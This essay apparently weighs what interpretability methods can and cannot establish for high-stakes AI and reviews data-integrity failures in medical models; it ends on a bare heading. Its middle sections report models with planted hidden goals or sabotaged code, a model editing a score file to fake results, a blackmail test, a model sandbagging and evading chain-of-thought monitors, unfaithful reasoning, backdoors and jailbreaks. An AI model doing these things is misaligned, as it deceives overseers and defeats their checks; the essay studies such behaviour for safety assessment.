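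These percentages need error bars. If each of the 50 prompts counts as one trial, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81% for the larger models and from about 40% to 67% for Haiku, so the test can't establish that the method works better on larger models. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* argues that researchers across the field usually report a single number without error bars, even when they watched the results as they came in or went looking for failures. The paper offers confidence intervals that stay valid in both cases. When these were applied to known circuits in GPT-2 Small, a small, old language model, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

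#### Ruling out other explanations

A swap can succeed even when the explanation for it is wrong. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence for such explanations, cites earlier work on an "interpretability illusion", in which an intervention changed the output by activating a dormant parallel route. The part of the network credited with the change was not responsible for it.

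Gurnee and colleagues tested some alternative explanations. One was that the pattern for "spider" might contain a trace of the answer 8, and its replacement a trace of 6, so that swapping the animals also partly swapped the answers. If so, swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth in the network as swapping the answers. It took effect about 17 percent earlier, as expected if the model identifies the animal first.

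The researchers also derived patterns for the middle step without the J-lens, by averaging activations over many prompts that implied the same thing. They split each pattern into the part that J-lens patterns could account for and the remainder. The first part made up only about 10–15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the first part fixed.

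Another experiment shows that a network can represent a concept without using it for a given task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped, for instance, the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The J-lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally often in all of these tasks. Someone who saw it there during the last task and concluded that the concept was driving the output would have been wrong, even though the concept was present.

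The J-lens can also miss information that the network has. To continue a text with fixed line lengths, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. The J-lens showed no numbers while the model did this, and swapping number patterns didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the character count, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer.

Barez and colleagues ask whether a component is necessary, sufficient and specific for a behaviour, how much of the behaviour it accounts for, and whether the finding still holds after changes such as rewording the prompt. The J-lens results do well on specificity. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest patterns at every word across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model still answered multiple-choice questions and classified sentiment about as well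 as before. The results do less well on coverage, because the patterns never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, and the model does a lot of its ordinary work without them.

#### An outside check

Anthropic was studying its own models, so replication by others matters a lot. The company published invited responses from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one response, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports reproducing the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He calls the evidence for some kind of internal working memory overwhelming.

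Nanda is more cautious about the details. On some of the Qwen prompts he looked at, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step, which weakens the argument from timing for those prompts. He expects the J-lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and thinks it is better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

Gurnee and colleagues list several of the same limits. The basic tool can only find concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single unit, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words. The tool doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" in a list has to guess the connection. It also produces some readings that nobody can interpret.

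### Circuits, feature dictionaries and hidden goals

The J-lens finds the intermediate results of a calculation but not the steps that connect them. Circuit tracing is meant to find those steps. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, used it to draw a graph of which features activated which others, and then tested the graph by intervening on the original network. Amodei's example of Dallas, Texas and Austin comes from this line of work. The researchers reported that they got a satisfying explanation for only a minority of the prompts they tried. The substitute also imitates the original imperfectly, so part of a graph may describe something that only the substitute does. This is Rudin's objection to explanation models, and it is why the graph would be only a guess without the interventions on the original network.

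When a language model adds two numbers, its description of how it got the answer has little to do with how it actually did so, according to Dehaene and colleagues' summary of one result from this work. The result bears directly on whether people can rely on a model's account of how it works.

Many such studies rely on sparse autoencoders, which are small, separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They hoped these features would be the model's real concepts, without the overlap that makes single neurons hard to read.

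In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using the dictionaries to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which fits one weight to each activation, did better, especially on kinds of request that it hadn't seen in training. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. If the dictionary entries had captured the network's own concept of harm, they would probably have beaten such a simple method. But the result doesn't prove that the entries are false, because an entry can describe the network accurately and still be poor at detecting harmful intent.

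*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites another unfavourable comparison, a benchmark called AxBench, in which prompting or further training often controlled a language model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. The paper also points out that many studies look only at the next word a model produces, whereas users get whole documents. The spider test has this limitation too.

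*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four families of methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction, and none passes all three. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Probes pass only on reproducibility, and concept bottleneck models only on falsifiability. Reading a model's attention weights, which record how much it draws on each earlier word, fails all three.

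#### Looking for a goal that someone planted

A harder test is whether these methods can find something that the investigators don't already know about. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that grade a language model's outputs during training. It then asked several teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The teams that could examine the weights and training data found the hidden goal, while a team that could only talk to the model did not. The successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so their success wasn't due to interpretability alone. But the exercise had a known right answer to check their findings against, which most audits don't have.

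The 2026 paper repeats the idea with the J-lens. In a model that had learned to appeal to the biases of reward models, the J-lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". Another model had learned to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, where its output looked unremarkable, the J-lens showed "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately" at the start of the response. It showed nothing similar in an unmodified model. These investigators knew what they were looking for, so their results are weaker evidence than those of a blind audit. A goal trained into a model on purpose may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

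Anthropic also describes a case from a real audit. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The J-lens showed the word "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Anyone who read the transcript could already see the edit. The word is a clue to how the network represented what it was doing, but nobody can check it against a known intention.

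Interventions are also harder to interpret when the model writes at length. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that could blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The unmodified model never does. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on, and when researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic concludes that the good behaviour may have depended partly on the model recognising a test. Nanda thinks this is probably true to some extent but describes a more mundane possibility. Suppressing the pattern for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word, and what it writes affects what it does next.

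All of this work requires access to a model's weights and activations. A hospital or bank that rents a model over the internet doesn't have that access, so it has to rely on the developer or on an outside auditor to whom the developer gives access.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

People are most tempted to trust a chain of thought as an explanation because anyone can read it. It is also fairly easy to test. A tester asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model reliably switches to C, the hint caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

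A model's chain of thought often doesn't mention a hint that the model used. *What Would Falsify It?* credits Turpin and colleagues with showing that chains of thought can systematically omit an influence that demonstrably determined the answer. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers ran hint tests on two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Each acknowledged the hint in fewer than half of the cases where it had used one. A reader would typically have found an orderly argument for the hinted answer, with no sign that the model had settled on the answer before producing the argument.

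The chain of thought can still be informative, especially on harder problems. A model could often answer hint questions without writing anything, so its answers to them depend little on the written steps. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-lens patterns, the model lost much less of its ability to solve school maths problems if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer at once. They infer that it had stored intermediate results in the text instead of internally. In such cases the written steps are part of the calculation, and they show a reader something about how the model reached its answer.

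Developers use chains of thought mainly for monitoring, in which a second system or a person reads the text for signs of misbehaviour. Monitoring doesn't require a full explanation, because text that leaves out most of the reasons for an answer can still reveal a plan to cheat. Researchers call this property monitorability, and it can get worse from one model to the next.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to avoid detection in OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and monitors sometimes missed it carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled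 for its new Astra model* quotes stronger wording from the model card, including "a substantial decrease" compared with previous models.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. On OpenAI's other measures, Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That comparison is reassuring only if the flags don't depend much on the chain of thought. A monitor that relies on incriminating text will raise fewer flags when the model writes less of it, even if the model's behaviour is no better. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

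Nanda suggests that the problem may grow because larger models can do more calculation before each word without writing it down. Current models write down intermediate steps because they can do only a limited amount. He therefore sees tools such as the J-lens as a backup, though these tools also miss some things.

### The strongest claim each method can support

A certifier or an investigator often wants assurance that nothing else influenced the output, for instance that a credit model did not use a person's postcode. This is easy to establish for a scorecard, because a person can read all of it. For a large network, no current method can support this kind of claim in general. Gurnee and colleagues decline to make the claim for their own tool, partly because a harmful behaviour that had become routine might bypass the patterns the tool reads.

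The narrower claims in the table are ones that somebody could check.

| Method | Strongest claim it can support today |
|---|---|
| Intrinsically interpretable model | This is the whole calculation, for every case. |
| Feature attribution | With this baseline and this way of removing inputs, this input accounts for this share of the output. |
| Saliency map that passes a randomisation test | The map depends on what the network learned. |
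| Counterfactual explanation | The model gives a different output when this input changes, as rerunning it confirms. |
| Reading internal features without intervening | This concept appears to be present and is worth testing. |
| Intervention on internal features | On these prompts, altering this feature changed the output as predicted in this share of trials. |
| Chain of thought | The model wrote these steps before answering. On problems too hard to solve silently, it probably used some of them. |

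## The argument that high stakes require interpretability

Nobody can yet establish, for a large network, that nothing improper influenced its output. Many people still think that AI systems in weapons, hospitals, vehicles and banks ought to be interpretable because so much depends on them. Rudin argues this about high-stakes decisions in general. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo, wants the US government to understand advanced systems well enough to use them with justified confidence. The reasoning behind such views runs roughly as follows:

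1. Some errors by these systems are grave or irreversible.
2. Testing can't cover all the conditions in which people will use the systems.
3. Knowing how a system works fills the gap that testing leaves.
4. Available methods supply that knowledge.
5. High-stakes systems should therefore be interpretable.

The high-stakes argument is about safety, and it would lose its force if a system could be proven never to make mistakes. Another argument for interpretability, which does not depend on the error rate, is that institutions owe people reasons for decisions that seriously affect them. A bank whose model predicted every default correctly would still owe a refused applicant an explanation. People often conflate the two arguments, although they call for different information. A certifier concerned with safety needs evidence about every case the system might meet, while the applicant needs an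 explanation of a single decision.

### Grave errors on both sides

Some errors cannot be undone, such as a fatal crash or a strike on the wrong building. A bank can reverse a mistaken loan refusal, but the applicant may already have lost the house.

Keeping a good system out of use can also lead to deaths. About 32,000 people a year were dying on US roads when Kalra and Paddock wrote *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND on how much test driving it would take to show that autonomous vehicles are safe. They cite an official estimate that human error causes more than 90 percent of crashes. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that allowing imperfect driverless cars on the road might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry. High stakes are a reason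 to demand strong evidence before anyone uses or rejects a system, but they don't determine what kind of evidence is needed.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. A tester who has just seen *n* successes wants to know how large *p* could still be. At the usual 95% confidence level, the limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

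$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model reads 3,000 scans without a mistake, the tester can claim that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but not that it is zero. In general, the tester needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure to claim an error rate below *p*.

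Kalra and Paddock treat each mile of driving as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that their death rate is lower, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, a distance found by dividing 3 by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. One death during the test would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths, and the same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far.

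| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 190 crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| 77 injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| One failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

The first three rates are for human drivers and count only reported crashes and injuries. The last is a hypothetical requirement for equipment whose failure would be catastrophic. One machine would have to run for about 340,000 years to meet it, and 10,000 machines running day and night would need 34 years.

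Testing is largely sufficient for failures that are fairly common. A few million miles is a practical distance to drive, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that Waymo's cars had already driven more than 20 million autonomous miles. A large commercial fleet can eventually cover 275 million miles, but by then its passengers and other road users have been exposed to the risk being tested. Testing does leave a gap for very rare, very serious failures if the evidence has to come before release.

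### When the test differs from the use

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Lorenzo Strigini accepts RAND's conclusion but makes this assumption explicit in a message to a system safety mailing list, which Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. For a car, the assumption covers the environment and the pattern of driving. A car tested in Arizona may later drive through snow. Strictly speaking, a software update also creates a new system with no record. Engineers may reasonably argue that the old miles still count because the update didn't change the brakes, but they need to know something about how the car works to make that argument.

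Even a large test may also include few examples of a rare event. Suppose one scan in 1,000 shows an unusual tumour. A test of 3,000 scans will include about three of them. If the model gets all three right, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3</sup>, or 63%, on its error rate for that tumour. Despite that test result, the model could miss more than half of these tumours in use.

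Random testing does little to protect against adversaries, because they don't choose inputs at random. Suppose someone has tampered with a model so that it misbehaves whenever it sees one particular string of eight letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a million random tests would have roughly a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding it, while the attacker, who knows the string, needs only one attempt. The Federation of American Scientists lists hidden backdoors of this kind among the weaknesses of current systems, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Developers can currently discover jailbreaks only by trying them.

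Some language models can also recognise a test and behave better during it, so more testing of the same sort wouldn't help.

### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* recommends combining test results with evidence from a system's design and verification. Bayesian statistics shows how this could shorten a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car either meets a target of one death per 100 million miles or is ten times as deadly. If an assessor starts with confidence *P* that the car meets the target, then after *n* miles without a death the odds in its favour are

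$$\frac{P}{1-P}\; e^{(p_{\text{bad}}-p_{\text{good}})\,n}$$

where *p*<sub>bad</sub> and *p*<sub>good</sub> are the two possible death rates per mile. To become 95% confident, an assessor who starts at 50% needs about 33 million miles. An assessor who starts at 90%, because of good evidence about the design, needs only about 8 million. If the bad car were just one and a half times as deadly as the good one, the distances would be about 590 million and 150 million miles. In both cases the design evidence removes three quarters of the driving.

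This only works if the assessor was right to start at 90%. A convincing but unfaithful explanation could make the assessor just as confident, and the car would then go on sale after a quarter of the testing it needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* uses a conservative form of Bayesian inference to reduce the risk that assessors will accidentally misuse the method.

Interpretability is only one source of such evidence. Engineers can verify that a separate emergency brake works without understanding the network that steers the car. But interpretability has a special advantage in unfamiliar conditions, because it can provide warnings that a record of past successes can't. Orgad and colleagues cite work that uses a model's internal signals to detect, during use, that an input is unlike the training data and the model is likely to fail on it.

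#### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine provides the best-known objection to the idea that people must understand a system to rely on it safely. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They were justified in using both drugs because patients got better.

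Doctors have also relied on plausible mechanisms that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than the alternatives, because they believed it made breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. More of them developed cancer and more died than in the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail there, even though their developers usually had a theory of why they should work.

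Philosophers who raise this objection conclude that a hospital should test a model on the exact task it will perform, compare it with current care and forbid other uses. If the hospital chooses a less accurate model because people can understand how it works, some patients will go undiagnosed whom the more accurate model would have caught.

The objection refutes the claim that understanding is always necessary, but it is less successful at showing that understanding adds nothing. Unlike the chemistry of aspirin, a model can change with a software update, and people may study it to find ways to make it fail. Fraudsters do this with banks' detection systems, and people who want to avoid surveillance do it with military ones, so past success is a poorer guide to how well these systems will work in future.

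A drug trial measures what happens to patients, whereas developers often test a diagnostic model only on stored images. An accurate warning does no good if the doctor ignores it, and doctors may be more inclined to ignore a system they can't understand. A slightly less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore lead to better care, though it would take a trial to find out. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that explanations that only approximate a model can improve the accuracy of clinicians and AI working together. Grote takes a middle position in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity is a problem insofar as it prevents a model from working reliably in new settings or leads doctors and machines to make worse decisions together.

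The case for interpretability also depends on whether a person checks the output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### More direct ways to the same end

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability is often a poor way to achieve the goals people want it for. Orgad and colleagues cite her among the critics who find that interpretability research has had little practical effect.

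Companies can address some high-stakes risks without explaining how their models work. If a bank fears that its model treats women unfairly, it can compare the model's decisions for men and women with similar finances. It doesn't need to know how the network computes a score. Reading a scorecard wouldn't settle the matter either, since a harmless-looking line about part-time work might affect mostly women. If a car company fears that its software fails in fog, it can test the car in fog, add radar or keep the car off the road until the fog clears. Explaining the network might take years and wouldn't make the car safer in the meantime.

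These direct measures require somebody to suspect the problem first. The bank compares men and women because it already worries about sex discrimination. If a model had learned to penalise people who apply on a Sunday, the bank might not think to check for it, whereas a person reading a scorecard would see the Sunday penalty at once.

Orgad and colleagues defend interpretability on similar grounds. Standard evaluations detect failures but can't show what causes them, and even a partial explanation can rule out some hypotheses and suggest a repair. But they concede that for many lines of research there is no decisive evidence that interpretability does better than the alternatives with little extra effort, and that earlier work suggests explanations don't reliably help people perform better. They want researchers to compare each method with ordinary tools such as rewriting the prompt or training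 the model further. Krishnan's objection would then have to be settled separately for each use, and the ordinary tools will sometimes work better.

### What current methods can promise

Available methods provide the necessary knowledge about intrinsically interpretable models, but mostly not about large networks. Orgad and colleagues say that verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is a largely unsolved problem, even when the model's weights are public.

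In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. They wrote shortly after Google DeepMind's researchers had made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and after Amodei had predicted something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years.

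Their verdict is too sweeping if it means that the field has produced no insight. Gurnee and colleagues' later spider experiment is a small but clear counterexample. The scepticism is justified when it comes to safety, though, because explaining how a model counts a spider's legs gives a certifier no assurance about the millions of other things the model might do.

Neel Nanda, whose team made that decision about sparse autoencoders, has also lowered his ambitions without giving up on the field. According to Orgad and colleagues, he and his co-authors argued in 2025 for a "pragmatic" approach: working on specific problems and measuring progress on meaningful test tasks, rather than trying only to reverse-engineer whole models. Success would give developers useful tools, such as a better way to detect one kind of misbehaviour, but it wouldn't give a regulator a complete account of the model.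 David Bau, another interpretability researcher, replies that curiosity is a good guide because nobody can predict which techniques will be useful. That is a reason to fund the research, but a certifier can't rely on results that don't exist yet.

Orgad and colleagues also argue that without interpretability, nobody can fully establish that a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended. Tests reveal what the model does, and a model with bad goals might behave well while people are watching. If they are right, full assurance is unavailable for today's large models, even when a safety review includes interpretability, because current methods can't provide it.

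According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, AI companies expect to need five to ten years to understand models reliably, but some experts thought that systems with human-level general abilities could arrive as early as 2027. If they did, governments would have to choose between using powerful systems they don't understand and falling behind rivals who do use them. A law that required full interpretability now would in effect ban large networks from high-stakes work. If regulators were unwilling to enforce that ban, they would probably have to accept documents that only look like explanations, which could make people more confident without making anyone safer.

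### Reasons owed to the people affected

A separate argument for interpretability is that people are owed reasons for decisions about them. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* states the general idea as an entitlement to explanations of an algorithm's outcomes. A loan applicant who knows why the bank refused her can correct a mistaken record, pay off a debt before she tries again, or object that the bank had no business considering that fact. She loses these options if the bank gives no reason, even if the refusal was right. This can happen without a black box, since a bank might keep quiet about its use of a simple scorecard or explain it in terms she can't follow.

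In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that many demands for transparency hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. They point out, as Lipton did, that human decisions are opaque too. They propose that explanations from machines should resemble the ones people give each other, which refer to beliefs and goals. On this view, a bank should tell a rejected applicant that her missed payment made it doubt she would repay, but it needn't describe the weights of its neural network.

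Young (2022) reports on psychological research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that humans are opaque but denies that their opacity is as worrying as that of AI. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly, vary little between people and are familiar from long experience. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and may pursue their instructions in ways that no person would consider. Human prejudice is at least fairly predictable, while a model might discriminate in a new way and hide it better. Hill argues that if new kinds of people appeared who were as varied, changeable and possibly indifferent to human concerns as AI systems, nobody should entrust decisions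 to them either.

Hill gives regulators a good safety reason to look harder at machines than at loan officers. That doesn't show that a loan applicant deserves a more technical explanation from a machine than from a person, and Zerilli and colleagues seem to be right that she doesn't. Their standard works less well after a malfunction. "The car believed that the road was clear" may fairly describe why an automated car failed to brake, but the engineers who repair it need to know what went wrong in the sensor or the code.

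An explanation in everyday language must still be faithful to the actual reasons for a decision. Sending a loan applicant a letter with a plausible but false reason wrongs her, whether a neural network or a loan officer made the decision.

### Which version survives

Interpretability is too demanding as a general requirement for safety. No method can make large networks interpretable, and people in medicine have long had good grounds to rely on treatments they didn't understand. A strict requirement would also exclude some systems that save lives.

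Interpretability is still useful as one layer of evidence. The Federation of American Scientists memo strongly favors interpretability, but it says that a strong safety strategy must also include robust evaluations and control measures. An interpretability result should count for more if somebody has checked that it is faithful to the model and if it addresses something the tests didn't cover. If researchers show by intervention that a diagnostic model relies on a mark from one brand of scanner, the hospital should restrict the model or test it again on other scanners. If they look for problems inside a large network and find none, the hospital has learned much less, because the methods miss many problems.

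The case is strongest when competing systems perform about equally well on the same tests. The buyer should then prefer the readable one, because it provides additional evidence with little loss of accuracy. For some high-stakes decisions, Rudin would ban black boxes wherever an interpretable model performed as well. The memo makes a related proposal for government purchasing. When the black box is clearly more accurate, the buyer has to judge how well the test results will carry over to actual use. A hospital with stable equipment and regular checks can give the measured advantage a lot of weight, but an army should give it less because its opponents will be looking for inputs on which the system fails.

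When people are owed reasons for a decision, that justifies requiring an explanation of the decision, but not of the whole model. A lender shouldn't use a model to decide on loan applications if it can't give refused applicants a true and usable reason, even if the model is the most accurate one available.

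## Data integrity and what interpretability adds to it

A model that people can read line by line may still make bad predictions because it learned from bad data. Interpretability doesn't repair the data, but it sometimes lets people notice the faults. How much it helps depends on the kind of fault, and "data integrity" can mean at least three different things.

Computer security specialists use "data integrity" to mean that nobody has altered the data without permission. NIST uses "integrity" this way, listing it with confidentiality and availability as things that a secure system maintains. X-rays that a hospital sends to a developer have integrity in this sense if every file arrives unchanged.

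Drug inspectors use "data integrity" to mean that the data are a good record. Their usual standard, ALCOA, requires a record to be attributable to whoever made it, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. A technician who fills in Monday's oven temperature from memory on Friday breaks this standard, even if nobody changes the entry afterwards.

The third meaning is that the data represent what the model is supposed to learn, so that patterns in them still hold where people will use the model. NIST discusses this under accuracy rather than integrity. Data can have integrity in the first two senses but lack it in this one, and checking files and signatures will not reveal the problem.

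### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable if-then rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described this rule and returned to data from the project. The records were correct. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send asthmatic patients home, they would have lost the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

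Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 30% die without it, and that 95% of them receive it. The death rate in the records is

$$0.95 \times 5\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 6.25\%$$

If 11% of the other patients die and a smaller share of the asthmatic patients do, a model will rank the asthmatic patients as safer. The model correctly predicts what happens under the usual care, but the hospital needs to know what would happen without that care.

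The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, had an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. The researchers assumed that the network had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew ways to correct that pattern, but they chose logistic regression because they worried about others they hadn't found. For example, if pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home.

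Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. It predicts the probability of death *p* from

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where each *f*<sub>j</sub> is a curve for one fact about the patient, such as age, and each *f*<sub>ij</sub> is a small map for a pair of facts. Doctors can look at every curve and map. The model scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843 and a random forest, a kind of black box, at 0.846.

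The model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but a doctor can correct this by changing one term. About 10.9% of patients in the data died. If the asthma term were −0.5 (an invented value), an otherwise average patient with asthma would get a predicted risk of about 6.9%. Setting the term to zero raises this to 10.9%, and setting it to +0.5 raises it to 16.7%. The data can't show which value is right, so somebody with medical knowledge has to choose it. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, notes that collecting the correct data would be unethical, presumably because doctors would have to withhold care from people with asthma.

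Deleting the asthma column and retraining might not work as well, because the dataset also records wheezing and the retrained model could learn part of the false pattern from that instead.

Reading the model exposed other oddities that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, but they wanted to investigate before changing the terms. The heart rate curve had a strange shape because 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which staff had apparently entered for any normal or unmeasured value. This is arguably a failure of the second kind of integrity, because the recorded zeros were false.

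The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A false pattern that happened to agree with medical opinion would probably have gone unnoticed. Other patterns are hard to judge. The predicted risk jumps at age 67, which might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and again at 86, which might be an accident of the data.

Whether the data are representative also depends on the use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the care that patients actually get. Using the same data to decide which patients to admit to hospital is dangerous.

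### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

An image network has no list of terms for a doctor to read, so a false pattern is harder to notice. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington and a patient-care network in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

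A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places but only 0.815 on the ones from Indiana. Much of the higher score requires no medical knowledge at all. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and simply ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If we draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the model gets the order right whenever the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, which happens about 73% of the time. In another 25% of cases both images come from the same hospital, and a tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore roughly

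$$0.73 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.25) \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model on their test images. Their real network scored lower on each hospital's X-rays alone, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai's and 0.733 for NIH's.

Neural networks can easily tell which hospital an image came from. One that Zech and colleagues trained for this purpose correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heat maps showed that it used the metal marker that technicians place in the corner to show left from right. Covering the marker wouldn't have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty.

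To see whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the trouble, Zech and colleagues resampled the training data and kept the overall rate fixed.

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Making the hospital a better clue to the diagnosis raised the model's score at the hospitals it was trained on, but not in Indiana. The Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the apparent fall there from 0.732 to 0.641 could be chance, but the gap between 0.899 at the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana is too large to be. The labelling software was also more likely to count possible pneumonia as pneumonia at Mount Sinai, so the hospitals differed in how their cases were labelled as well as in their patients.

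A hospital can't avoid the problem just by training a model on its own images. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers realised only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

#### Half the performance gone

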